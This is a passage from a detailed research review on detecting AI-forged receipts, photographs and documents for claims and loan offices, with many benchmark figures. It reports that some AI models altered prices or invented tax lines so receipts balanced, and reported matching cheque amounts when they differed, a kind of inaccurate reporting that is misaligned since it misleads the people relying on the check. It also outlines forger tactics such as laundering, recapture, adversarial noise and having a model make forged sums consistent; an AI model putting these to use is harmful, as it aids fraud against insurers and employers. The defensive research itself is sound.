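New image types alone did not lower scores, but new generators did, and localisation almost failed on forgeries made with commercial apps. People made these forgeries with Meitu, CamScanner, WPS and Quark, which anyone can install. Qu and colleagues attribute the poor scores to the apps' private models and to processing that hides the models' traces. Someone forging a receipt on a phone would probably use an app like these, so the localisation score of 0.123 on these forgeries is a better guide for a claims office than 0.836.

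TextShield-R1 reached 88.8% accuracy on three methods left out of its training, slightly above its score on familiar ones. But those three methods, SR-Net, ControlNet and TextDiffuser-2, are older than the GPT-4o images in its training data, so the result doesn't show that it can detect forgeries made with tools newer than those it was trained on.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of retraining in *Hypothesis-Evidence Interaction for Localizing Open-Ended Image Forgeries*. They trained Mesorch, a published localisation tool, on conventional edits, then trained it again with AI-inpainted photographs from the SAGI-D collection added. Its F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.74 on other SAGI-D images, but only from 0.40 to 0.53 on edits by DALL-E 2, which neither training set included. Their own method, which revises Mesorch's map in several steps, fell from 0.64 to 0.60 on DALL-E 2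 edits after the extra training.

Detection of splices transfers somewhat better to new tools. *EDGER* (Le-Phan, Le and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on edits by Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and Firefly and tested it on 3,043 spliced photographs made with other tools. The detector reached a mean IoU of 0.590, while IML-ViT, MVSS-Net and CAT-Net, retrained on the same data, scored between 0.35 and 0.37. It examines each picture in pieces at full resolution. One part of the network looks for the border of the spliced patch, and another classifies whether each piece looks regenerated. The result is encouraging for the kind of edit that should worry an insurer most, but most of the unfamiliar tools are also built on Stable Diffusion. The score covers only altered images, so it doesn't measure false alarms on unaltered ones.

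### How quickly a detector decays

*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) uses AI-GenBench, where detectors train on older generators and are tested on newer ones, following the release order of 36 generators from 2017 to 2024. Most cross-generator tests ignore release order.

*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) estimates how quickly detectors decay. It models a detector's AUC after k new generators as 0.5 + T × 0.54^k, where T is the detector's initial AUC minus 0.5, the AUC of random guessing. Under this model, a detector that starts at 0.90 falls to 0.72, 0.62 and 0.56 after one, two and three new generators. In the study, even the best training strategy fell to the level of guessing within three steps.

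That is hard to reconcile with FOX, whose average was only 0.027 lower for the newest 14 generators than for all 33. The factor of 0.54 is probably too pessimistic for the best detectors, because it averages over many training strategies, including weak ones. FOX's result is too optimistic for small edits, because it comes from wholly generated images, which contain evidence in every pixel.

Results on images that people actually circulated lie in between. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested detectors on AI-generated images used in misinformation and found that performance fell by roughly 16% to 36% between early 2023 and late 2025. The false positive rate hardly changed, so almost all of the loss came from missed fakes. This decay is hard to notice, because an office with an ageing detector would see fewer flags without more complaints from honest customers, and might conclude that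 fraud was falling.

### What an update takes

To update a localisation tool, researchers need original images, the new editor's versions of them, and a mask showing what changed. Making the masks used to be the hard part for redrawn pictures, because subtracting one file from the other reveals little. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a program that matches recognisable points in the two images to undo any cropping or shifting by the editor. The program then compares what a general-purpose vision model detects at each position and marks where the content differs.

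Labelling 354,258 image pairs this way took about 103 hours on eight GPUs, or roughly one second per pair. Three volunteers checked 200 masks and judged 172 accurate and 8 seriously wrong. Most of the errors were in edits that changed only an object's colour, such as a red apple turned green. This could matter in court, since the fakes McConvey and colleagues made include traffic lights with a changed colour.

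The images are also cheap, since the 54,258 Nano Banana edits in the collection would cost about $2,100 at Google's price of $0.039 each. For documents, Koltsov and colleagues retrained the DocTamper detector on 8,000 images, cut into 53,751 patches. None of these teams measured how few examples of a new editor's output are enough, but the figures suggest that a well-equipped group could update a detector within days or weeks of getting access to a new editor.

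The Ant Group team has automated part of the work. When a new image model appears, software calls its public interface, chooses prompts and source images, and produces a batch of fakes for training. Public tools take longer to catch up with new models. Nano Banana came out in August 2025, and by the time *PromptForge-350k* appeared in 2026, Google had released Nano Banana Pro.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes most detector updates today as manual, made through occasional datasets, competitions and ad hoc retraining. The researchers run a system that pays participants to contribute new fakes and examples designed to fool the detector. They tested a frozen copy, so their results don't show how fast the system adapts.

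Each update can also make a detector worse at catching earlier fakes. *DECODE* (2026) therefore adds generators one at a time and measures accuracy on each new one and how much accuracy falls on earlier ones. The Ant Group team found that adding about 14 million face images to 2.3 million lowered DeFakerOne's performance on face fakes by 4.9%. Adding everyday photographs improved results on photographs by about 16.5% but made results on documents and faces worse until the team rebalanced the mixture. Replacing the vision-language model with a newer one cut performance on documents by 10% to 13%, probably because newer models compress images more heavily and lose the fine detail around letters. An insurer that handles both car photographs and invoices would need to retest on both after every update.

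### What retraining cannot recover

A detector may score poorly on a new editor because it hasn't learned the trace that editor leaves, which retraining can fix. Or the file may hold too little evidence for any detector.

In the second case, detection has a statistical limit. The total variation distance δ between genuine and edited files is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. For any detector, recall minus the false positive rate can't exceed δ, however much data it trains on.

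Small edits make δ smaller. Suppose each altered pixel carries a small amount of evidence d, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If the n altered pixels are independent, δ is at most √(nd/2). Take a made-up value of 0.00002 for d:

- For an object of 300 by 300 pixels, the limit on δ is 0.95, which barely restricts a detector.
- For a price of 96 by 32 pixels, it is 0.18. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine files could then catch at most about 23% of the forgeries.

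Real pixels aren't independent, and nobody has measured d for a current editor. Still, the example shows that the same faint trace can be enough to detect an edit in a photograph but nearly useless for detecting one in a receipt.

The gap between the two columns of ICL-Net's scores roughly shows how much of the shortfall is lag. For Nano Banana, training on the editor raised IoU from 0.19 to 0.51, so at least 0.32 of the shortfall was recoverable. The rest could be due to lost information, errors in the masks or weaknesses in the network. The document training in *Beyond Natural Images* barely helped on Nano Banana 2, but that could be entirely lag, because none of the training forgeries came from Google's model.

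Retraining cannot help a pixel detector catch some forgeries. Koltsov and colleagues found that their retrained detector could not pick up any trace of one cleanly printed word being replaced with another, so they added a model to read the text.

A direct test would be to retrain a detector on thousands of small spliced edits made with one current editing tool, test it on other edits made with the same tool, and see whether the score stops rising as the training set grows. *AIForge-Doc* would allow something close to this, since 3,249 of its forgeries are outside the test set. Until someone runs this experiment, it is unclear how much retraining would improve TruFor's weak AUC of 0.599 on GPT-Image-2 receipts.

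### Editors without training data

Labelled examples exist only for editors that a researcher can run. A forger can fine-tune an open model on a home computer, or pass one tool's output through another, and never share the result. A claims office receives the forged files, but without labels. The cases it later confirms as fraud are mostly ones that someone caught, so training on them teaches the detector more about forgeries it can already find. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) assumes a defender in this position, with a fixed threshold and no labelled images from future generators.

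Even a public editor causes some delay, because nobody outside the company that built it has a collection of its edits on release day. If an app has no programming interface, people have to make the examples by hand, as Qu and colleagues did for 12,000 of theirs. The company could remove most of this delay by producing labelled edits before release and sharing them with detector developers, but this would not help with private editors.

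Training on many different generators is the best available protection against an unknown one. It should work fairly well when the private editor is a modified open model, since ICL-Net still scored an IoU of 0.36 to 0.57 on open editors it hadn't trained on. For a proprietary model that shares little with the training set, it is more realistic to expect scores like the 0.19 on Nano Banana and 0.123 on the commercial apps.

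## What happens when the traces are disturbed on purpose or by ordinary processing?

Most image files change on their way to a claims office. The phone enhances the picture, a messaging app shrinks and recompresses it, and some people submit a photograph of a printout. Few people do this to hide anything, but these steps weaken the same traces a careful forger would want to remove.

### Compression and resizing

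Many older synthetic-image detectors fall to nearly 50% accuracy after heavy JPEG compression (quality 50), according to AIGIBench, the set of tests in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond Natural Images* cites this result but gives the quality as 95, which is very mild compression. The 50% figure doesn't apply to lightly compressed files.

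Li, Yan and colleagues retrained 11 detectors on images from two older generators and tested them on 25 collections of fakes. After compression, nine of the 11 had an average accuracy within two percentage points of 50%. The table shows six of them.

| Detector | Fakes caught, before compression | Fakes caught, after compression | Genuine images passed, after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 63.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
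| AIDE | 67.0% | 1.5% | 98.9% |
| FreqNet | 66.4% | 1.4% | 99.5% |
| LaDeDa | 54.9% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| CLIPDetection | 71.5% | 33.0% | 91.1% |
| CNNDetection | 11.6% | 17.2% | 94.3% |

The detectors didn't start guessing. They called almost everything genuine, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test.

Adjusting the threshold would help only some detectors. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine images. SAFE's average precision fell from 82.6% to 48.7%, about what guessing gives here, so compression removed the evidence it used. CLIPDetection's fell only from 75.6% to 71.6%. It still ranked the images nearly as well, and most of its missed fakes were missed because their scores had dropped below a fixed threshold.

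Part of the collapse may come from how researchers build training sets. Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, point to earlier evidence that many collections pair compressed genuine photographs with uncompressed fakes, so a detector can learn that compression means "genuine". The same flaw can make a detector look more robust than it is. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), heavy compression seemed to raise one detector's AUC by 0.022, but half of that gain vanished when the researchers saved all the images the same way.

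Newer detectors cope much better. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests its detector, CuRe, on the 20 AIGIBench collections of wholly generated images. CuRe's balanced accuracy was 92.8% at quality 100, 91.7% at quality 50 and 90.4% at quality 30. Its closest rival, GAPL, scored 91.3% at quality 100 and lost only about two points at quality 90, but fell to 81.9% at quality 50 and 74.7% at quality 30. The detector in *DailyBench* (2026) was still 74% to 85% accurate on three difficult generators at quality 50. Both papers test their own detectors, and neither result covers small edits.

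Resizing does less damage on average than heavy compression, but the effect varies widely between detectors. When Li, Yan and colleagues halved each image and enlarged it again, SAFE's recall fell from 63% to 16%, while LGrad's rose from 40% to 57%. A screenshot has a similar effect, because it redraws the picture at the size shown on the screen and saves it as a new file.

Forgery localisation also loses accuracy after a single JPEG save, as *TGIF* showed, but real social networks sometimes do less damage. In *CBDiff* (2025), TruFor's F1 on three older collections of edited photographs was 0.67, 0.75 and 0.35 after the images passed through Facebook, and 0.66, 0.75 and 0.32 after WhatsApp. Those collections predate current editors, and their edits probably have visible edges that survive compression. *SDiFL* (2025) reports that every localisation tool it tested lost accuracy on social networks.

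### Forwarding, printing and rephotographing

People often forward a picture several times before anyone examines it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 genuine and 10,000 AI-generated images through platforms such as WhatsApp, WeChat and Facebook, two to six times each. They also recaptured images by scanning or photographing printouts, or by photographing a screen or projection. They fine-tuned 16 of their 17 detectors on part of the collection.

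| Detector | Fakes caught, original files | Fakes caught, after forwarding | Fakes caught, after recapture | Genuine images flagged, after recapture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| GramNet | 81.3% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 38.0% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 16.9% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Of the five detectors, SAFE was the best on clean files but nearly useless after they were forwarded. DIRE still worked after forwarding but not after recapture. GramNet and AIDE look robust, but they raise too many false alarms for an insurer to accept. DRCT has the best balance, but it still missed more than a third of the recaptured fakes.

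*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) retested the collection with simple classifiers built on recent general-purpose vision models. The one based on DINOv3 caught 93% of the fakes in their original form, 71% after forwarding and 65% after recapture, and flagged no more than 5% of genuine images in any of the three tests. Another, based on SigLIP2, flagged 13% of the genuine originals and 51% of the same pictures after forwarding. Ordinary processing can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed fakes, depending on the detector.

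### Phone enhancement and AI compression

Phones combine several exposures and often use neural networks to remove noise, so an untouched photograph can have some of the texture of AI output. Keuper and Keuper used an iPhone to photograph the same scenes in good light and in poor light, which triggers more enhancement. One detector, DCT, accepted all the well-lit photographs as genuine but only half of the dim ones. The evidence is thin, since the experiment used a few dozen photographs and the other five detectors did no worse in poor light.

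A much larger test had mixed results. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) ran 12 detectors on 9,115 phone photographs from the web. They set each threshold at the point where misses and false alarms were equal on another collection. Several detectors flagged at most 11% of the phone photographs when that collection was based on an older image generator, but between 17% and 91% when it was a 2026 mix of AI images. UnivFD's share rose from 0.2% to 39.1%.

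von Stryk and Keuper take this as support for the view that phone processing confuses detectors, but weak detectors explain much of it. The best AUC on the 2026 mix was 0.624. If scores follow normal curves, a detector that weak has equal error rates only when it flags about 41% of genuine images of any kind, which is close to UnivFD's result. The rates near 91% do suggest that some detectors find phone photographs especially suspicious. The newest phones are still untested, because only 212 of the 935,399 photographs in the pool came from models released in 2021 or later.

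AI-based file formats could disrupt detection more. JPEG AI is a compression standard that uses a neural network to rebuild the picture. In *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024), one detector's false positive rate on four of five image sets rose from 18–57% to 99% at the strongest compression. At the lightest compression, it was 57–83%. The rate hardly changed on the fifth set, which consisted of faces.

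Masud and colleagues propose a partial remedy for phones, a method for recovering the picture as it was before the AI step. In one of their examples, low-light enhancement had made a QR code unreadable, which would be reason enough for an examiner to want the earlier version.

### Laundering by regeneration

A forger can run a finished forgery through an image model again to redraw the whole image without changing its visible content. This targets camera noise and compression history. Tailanián, Gardella and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* that diffusion models deceived forensic tools better than earlier laundering methods and kept a more natural look.

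Detection can fail almost completely. In *TGIF2*, CAT-Net scored near zero on the redrawn images, and generative super-resolution did nearly as much harm.

One defence is to look for the laundering itself. Researchers simulate it by passing genuine photographs through the encoder and decoder of a diffusion model without editing them. In *Simplicity Prevails*, the classifiers built on general-purpose vision models flagged only 0.4% to 17% of such photographs. DDA, a detector trained partly on such images, flagged 68% to nearly 100%, depending on the encoder.

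The defence also works on documents when the detector's training covered the model used. *Beyond Natural Images* reports that DDA caught 95% of document photographs that had passed through the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and B-Free caught 91%, both at a 5% false alarm rate. On documents that a newer model had lightly redrawn, the figures were 23% and 17%. Like retraining on edits, retraining on laundered images therefore helps mainly with the models in the training set. It also doesn't help an examiner determine why someone processed the file.

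### Perturbations aimed at a detector

An adversarial perturbation is a faint pattern computed to push a detector's score towards "genuine". It doesn't need to remove any trace, because a detector combines evidence from a very large number of pixels, and many changes too small to see can together move the score a long way if they all push in the same direction.

Random noise can sharply reduce detection even when it isn't designed to fool a detector. When Li, Yan and colleagues added faint random noise to images, SAFE's recall fell from 63% to 1.2% and AIDE's from 67% to 22%. CLIPDetection's fell only from 72% to 59%, so detectors differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to noise. A pattern designed against SAFE or AIDE should have the same effect at a lower strength.

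Keeping a detector secret makes it harder, but not impossible, to calculate a pattern that fools it. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026) considers an attacker who can't access the target detector and so designs the pattern against substitutes. The attack relies on transfer, meaning that a pattern that fools one detector often fools others of similar design. A defender can reduce transfer by using an unusual design or training on perturbed images. Recompression may also help, because the pattern is a weak signal in the pixels.

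### Recaptured forgeries

Recapture targets every digital trace at once. A forger prints an altered document and scans or photographs the printout, so the new file has genuine sensor noise and one compression history across the whole page. Zhao, Chen and Huang (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Forgery Attack on Document Images*, forged identity documents this way and fooled some existing document authentication systems. The paper predates current image models, which draw replacement text much better.

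Rephotographing is harder to detect in documents than in photographs of scenes. A rephotographed street scene has lost its depth, and a photographed screen often shows moiré, a wavy pattern caused by the overlap of the screen's pixel grid and the camera's. According to Zhao, Chen and Huang, a printed document shows neither clue, because the original and the copy are both flat paper.

Some tools try to detect the recapture instead of the edit. The classifier in *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) uses moiré, softened edges and uneven light to detect photographs of a screen, and was designed to stop people from forwarding them. It was 98.9% accurate, though high-quality pictures of modern OLED screens remain a weakness. That figure doesn't carry over to printed receipts, which have no moiré. Many honest employees submit scans of photocopies to expense offices, so evidence of recapture justifies little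 more than a request for the paper receipt.

### Planted traces

Someone may also want a genuine image to look forged, for example to discredit a photograph of an accident. To cause this false positive, they only need to add a trace that detectors associate with AI.

DDA's results on laundered images show how easily this could work. It flagged photographs, in some tests nearly all of them, that were genuine in content and had only been passed through an encoder and decoder. The version of TruFor that Nguyen and colleagues retrained has a similar weakness, since it could often pick out photographs in which the edit had been undone. Neither experiment studied attempts to frame anyone, so they show that the weakness exists but not that people exploit it.

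The best defence is another copy of the photograph, such as the original file on the photographer's phone, because an examiner can compare the two and see that the content matches. Without another copy, a whole-image score can't separate a planted trace from a real edit. A detector that ignores harmless regeneration would resist planting, but it would also miss laundering. DDA and the classifiers based on vision models are at opposite ends of this trade-off.

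### Does the forger win by moving last?

The pessimistic argument is that a detector is fixed once published, so a forger can run it on each attempt and submit only a file that passes. If the detector catches 90% of attempts and the outcomes are independent, a forger who makes 25 attempts has a 93% chance that at least one passes. In practice, attempts made with the same editing tool share the same traces and tend to fail together. But the forger can then switch tools or finish the work by hand, as with the refined Photoshop edits in the CIFAR corpus, all of which passed the best detector tested.

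The forger has this advantage only if they can test files against the detector. If the detector is secret, the same forger has to submit one file blind and has a 10% chance of success. An office can preserve the secrecy by withholding scores from claimants and by avoiding online forms that instantly accept or reject a file, since these let a forger practise. Secrecy does nothing against laundering or recapture, because neither requires any knowledge of the detector. The people who forwarded images for Li, Wang and colleagues defeated SAFE without trying to.

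Several detectors are harder to beat than one if they use different evidence. TruFor catches roughly 25% of the forgeries in *AIForge-Doc* at a 5% false positive rate. Averaging the scores of three equally good detectors would raise that to about 50%, if their errors were independent. Three detectors that all depend on camera noise would gain much less, and one round of regeneration could defeat all three. An office should therefore mix methods. The results for DIRE and AIDE after recapture show how differently two detectors can respond to the same processing.

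Disturbing the traces can also spoil the picture, though Tailanián and colleagues found that diffusion models keep a natural look better than older methods did. Redrawing a document can still alter its small print or background, and an identity card's microtext may not survive a printer. An office can refuse a file that is too blurred to examine, but it should then ask for a better picture, because refusals also inconvenience honest customers with old phones.

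Asking for the original file is probably the most useful response. It removes the excuse that a messaging app erased the traces, and it gives localisation tools the conditions in which they detect splices best. A forger then has to produce a file that looks as if it came straight from a camera, which is harder than producing a convincing picture. Some honest people will have only the forwarded copy, so failing to supply the original is weak evidence of forgery.

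Most forgers probably take little care. Someone who changes a total in a chat assistant and uploads the result has no reason to study detectors. Their share is hard to estimate because an office knows only about the forgers it caught, who are likely to be the careless ones. Even careless forgers can make detection harder by accident, since sending a file through WhatsApp gives them much of the benefit of laundering.

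The forger also has the last move only until submitting the file. After that, the forger can't change it, while detectors keep improving, so an insurer can retest old claims whenever a new editor's traces become known. Retesting can recover money or support a prosecution, but only if the traces were still in the file when it arrived and the insurer hasn't destroyed them by shrinking and recompressing uploads to save storage.

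## Do human reviewers and AI models notice what pixel detectors miss?

A person or a general-purpose AI model that accepts images can check whether the prices on a receipt add up to the total, which a pixel detector can't do. A contradiction like a wrong total survives compression, laundering and recapture because it is in the document's content. If the forger left no contradiction, the reviewer has to judge by appearance.

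### Small edits judged by eye

People are bad at judging small edits by eye. In *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, Deng (2026) showed 59 people photographs with spliced edits, in which an AI model had replaced one object, and tracked their gaze through their webcams. Some replacements were plausible, such as a cat for a dog, and others were implausible, such as a toaster for a dog.

Participants looked at the edited area in 81% of trials but judged only about half of the edited photographs correctly. Large edits held their gaze for longer, but recognising an edit depended mainly on whether the new object made sense. When it didn't, the odds of a correct answer roughly doubled. Forgers normally choose something that makes sense, such as a believable amount on a receipt.

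Splicing also makes edits harder for people to see. In a test with 153 people, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports 63.8% accuracy when a model had redrawn the whole photograph and 56.2% when only the edited patch differed from the original. *CannyEdit* (2025), which introduces an editing method, reports a test in which people saw an edited photograph beside a real one. General users picked out the edited one 49.2% of the time, and people with training or experience in AI-made images did so 42.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about the same on pairs of documents in the second version of *AIForge-Doc*.

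### Underwriters and AI-edited loan documents

Professional reviewers can also compare names, account numbers and sums. In October 2026, Ren, Shen and colleagues tested how often reviewers catch a forgery this way (*Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*). The researchers started with 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, that one person had downloaded from 12 banks, employers and other issuers. AI coding agents replaced that person's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three fictitious applicants, producing 134 forged files.

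The agents rewrote text inside the native PDFs and kept the issuers' fonts and layout. They changed no amounts, dates or balances. But the edits introduced mismatches, such as one account number in a statement's summary and another in its details, or different taxpayer numbers on two forms for the same applicant. Ren and colleagues knew about these and left them in.

Three freelancers with experience as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files without knowing they had been altered. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear", 15 "suspicious" and two "insufficient information". Ren and colleagues compared the reviewers' reasons with the original files and found that only 14 judgements (10.6%) cited something the edit had caused. All 14 were based on mismatched identifiers.

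| Identifier mismatch | Judgements | Cited an effect of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only with another file from the same applicant | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None | 31 | 0 |

Mismatches between files were much harder to catch, probably because the reviewer had to look up a number in another document. Nobody reported that the account numbers on bank statements and payslips didn't match.

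No reviewer pointed to a visible flaw caused by the edit. In seven judgements, reviewers said that transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent, but the genuine statements had the same shading. Reviewers suspected three files only because of genuine features, such as tax amounts below one dollar that seemed to be missing their first digits. Nobody mentioned that the pay stubs' bookmarks still contained the original holder's name, though the reviewers' PDF viewers may not have displayed it. Software can examine such hidden parts of a file, and *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (2026) describes a tool that compares a PDF's structure with that of other PDFs from the same issuer.

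With only three reviewers, the 10.6% is a weak estimate of what the profession would catch. Every file was forged, so the study can't measure how often reviewers would accuse an honest applicant. One reviewer changed 18 of the 132 labels from "suspicious" to "clear" after submitting them. Only the first author decided whether each concern traced back to an edit. The authors work for or with Scam AI, a detection company.

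The conditions may have made the reviewers look worse than they are. They earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows roughly one to four minutes per file, and a lender could also have contacted the issuers. But a more careful forger would have removed all the clues they caught by using one consistent replacement for each identifier. Nobody has tested a fully consistent package.

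### Wholly invented receipts and photographs

People and AI models do better on receipts generated entirely by a model. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same company, used 935 receipts generated by OpenAI's models and 300 genuine ones. Thirty people rated how realistic the receipts looked from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a rating of 3 or less as "fake". Five AI models judged directly whether the receipts were fake after checking their appearance, arithmetic, and facts such as the address.

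| Judge | Invented receipts flagged | Genuine receipts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| People, from their ratings | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |

F1 on whole images was 0.975 for Claude and 0.852 for people. Flagging every receipt would have scored 0.862, because three-quarters of them were fake, so the table is a better guide than F1. The comparison is also unfair to the people, who rated only the receipts' appearance and typically spent 14 seconds on each. Their ratings separated fake from genuine receipts more widely than any model's did.

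Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' lead to arithmetic. Claude flagged sums that didn't add up on 97.2% of the invented receipts, and Gemini on 85.9%. Nobody checked these sums independently, and a model may be more likely to report an error in a receipt it has already flagged as suspicious. When the researchers simulated forgeries with correct arithmetic, Claude's F1 fell only to 0.918, so it had plenty of other evidence, such as addresses like "Anytown, USA" on some of the invented receipts.

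Better image generators remove much of this advantage. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. They had six generators make a counterpart of each, then asked 136 people without forensic training and four AI models to tell real from synthetic.

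| Generator | Fakes caught by people | Fakes caught by AI models, average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

People were right 64.8% of the time overall, but they wrongly rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts and lists. They often cited creases, warping or uneven alignment, which are normal on thermal paper. A claims office that simply tells staff to be more suspicious could therefore accuse more honest customers.

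The four models made the opposite mistake, accepting most of the fakes from the best generators but never calling a genuine photograph synthetic. Only 20 of the genuine images were receipts or lists, so the test could easily have missed a false alarm rate of several per cent on receipts. Asking several models adds little, because all four missed the same 38.8% of the fakes. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed only about 10%.

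People and models often got different images wrong, so combining their judgments should help. One person rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would plate them together, while all four models accepted it. Still, most people and most models were wrong about the same 15.2% of images.

### Changing one number on a genuine receipt

An entirely invented receipt can contain errors in its address, its products and every sum. In an edited receipt, the shop, the products and most of the prices are real, so the only possible inconsistency is between the new value and the genuine ones around it. This probably helps explain why GPT-4o performed close to chance on the spliced forgeries in *AIForge-Doc*.

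Suppose a hardware shop sells paint for 12.50, brushes for 8.00 and tape for 4.50, and adds 8% tax. The items must add up to the subtotal, the tax must be 8% of the subtotal, and the subtotal and tax must add up to the total.

| Line | Genuine | Only the total changed | Paint price changed and sums updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 12.50 | 12.50 | 72.50 |
| Brushes | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Tape | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
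| Subtotal | 25.00 | 25.00 | 85.00 |
| Tax | 2.00 | 2.00 | 6.80 |
| Total | 27.00 | 91.80 | 91.80 |

Both forgeries show a total of 91.80. Changing only the total creates a contradiction, because 25.00 plus 2.00 is 27.00. Changing only the paint price would also create one, because the items would no longer add up to the subtotal. The forgery in the last column passes every check, but the forger has to change four numbers.

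Arithmetic checks can help even when a forger defeats them, because those extra changes give pixel detectors more evidence. In the earlier made-up example of one altered price, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of genuine files could catch at most about 23% of the forgeries. With four altered numbers of the same size, that limit rises to about 40%.

Arithmetic checks help only with amounts that must agree with other amounts. A taxi receipt may show only the fare, and changing a date or phone number doesn't affect any total. Genuine receipts can also fail the check because of a discount, a tip or a fold that hides a line, so a failure is a good reason to ask the customer about the receipt but doesn't prove forgery.

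Longer documents are harder to change consistently. If a forger raises one deposit on a bank statement by 1,000, every later running balance has to rise by 1,000, and so does the opening balance on the next statement. An office can also compare a receipt with the card statement, or the pay on a payslip with the bank deposit. Ren and colleagues warn that honest applicants' records may not match because they have several accounts or recently changed address. They didn't measure how many false alarms such comparisons would cause.

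### AI models as consistency checkers

AI models can run these checks on thousands of documents, more than a human reviewer has time for. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to look for visual flaws and contradictions together. In the paper's example, the altered statistics on a forged baseball card look flawless, but the card lists a batting average of .381 for 135 hits in 480 attempts, which works out to .281. It also has a player born in 1987 turning professional in 1992. On T-IC13, a collection of altered text images, the model's average F1 was 23.4% higher than GPT-4o's. That score doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking the logic and how much from extra training on visual flaws.

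A checker has to read the numbers correctly before it can compare them, but models sometimes "correct" what they read. When Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on real receipts in *From Recognition to Reasoning*, some models, particularly Gemini 3 Pro, occasionally changed an item's price or invented a tax line so that the items matched the total. On the hardware receipt, such a model might report an extra charge of 64.80, which would remove the mismatch before anyone checked for it.

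Cheques provide a cleaner test because they give the amount once in figures and once in words. In *CARLAR Influence*, Choi, Paul and Singh (2026) tested two models on 722 cheques on which the two amounts differed. GPT-4.1 reported matching amounts for 5% to 10% of them, depending on the collection, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet for 4% to 5%, so a check that compared the reported amounts would have passed these cheques. When they blacked out the figures on 124 of the cheques, the rates rose to 71% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for Claude, which suggests that the models often filled in the hidden amount from the words.

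The models' confidence was a poor warning of false agreement. In a wider set of 243 cheques, some with one amount missing from the records, GPT-4.1's average confidence in the figures was 95 out of 100 when its two amounts wrongly agreed, compared with 84 overall. Reading the figures from a tight crop, with the words out of view, cut the rate of false agreement to between 0.4% and 1.6%. Cropping the words instead raised it to about 15%, so an office would need to test its own set-up.

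When a model checks a document, ordinary software should do the sums. In *DocMIDE* (2026), a model read ten prices correctly but added them up to 192.95 instead of 191.95, an error that would make a genuine receipt look forged. A model can also write the checking program, as in *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025). One check in that paper applies only to German driving licences issued between March 2000 and March 2010. Models without extra training had low success rates at writing such checks. Newer models probably read and program better, but *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues at American Express, 2026) describes research on finding contradictions with language models as relatively limited.

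### Forgers can run the same checks

A model that can find a contradiction can also help remove it. It can list the numbers that depend on the paint price, calculate new ones, and check the finished receipt again. This only requires reading a receipt and adding up a column of numbers, so a model can do it even if it is bad at recognising forgeries, as GPT-Image-2 was even with its own. At Google's price, the four edits cost about 16 cents.

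Consistency checks will catch mostly careless forgers, who are probably the majority, and will become less useful as editing tools start to update related numbers automatically. Forgers will find it much harder to remove contradictions with records they don't control. A claimant who changes a receipt's total from 27.00 to 91.80 can make every line agree with the new total, but can't change the 27.00 on the employer's copy of the company card statement. The employer loses this protection if the claimant paid in cash or also supplies the card statement.

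## Can file structure, signatures or issuer records show that a document is unaltered?

A digital signature can prove that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, and a bank can confirm a payment it recorded. Both checks work no matter how small or realistic the edit is. But most receipts and photographs that claims offices receive have no signature, and asking the issuer takes time, so the offices also look for weaker evidence inside the file.

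### The structure of a PDF

A native PDF consists of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and blocks of text, and a table of their positions. Many editors save a change as a revision, a set of new objects and a new table added to the end of the file, and leave the old version in place. An examiner can often cut off the last revision and read the earlier text, so a careless forger who changes an amount may submit a file that still contains the real one.

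Fonts and metadata can also suggest that a file was edited. Editing software may add its own font to draw the new digits. The producer field names the software that wrote the file, and some programs add a modification date.

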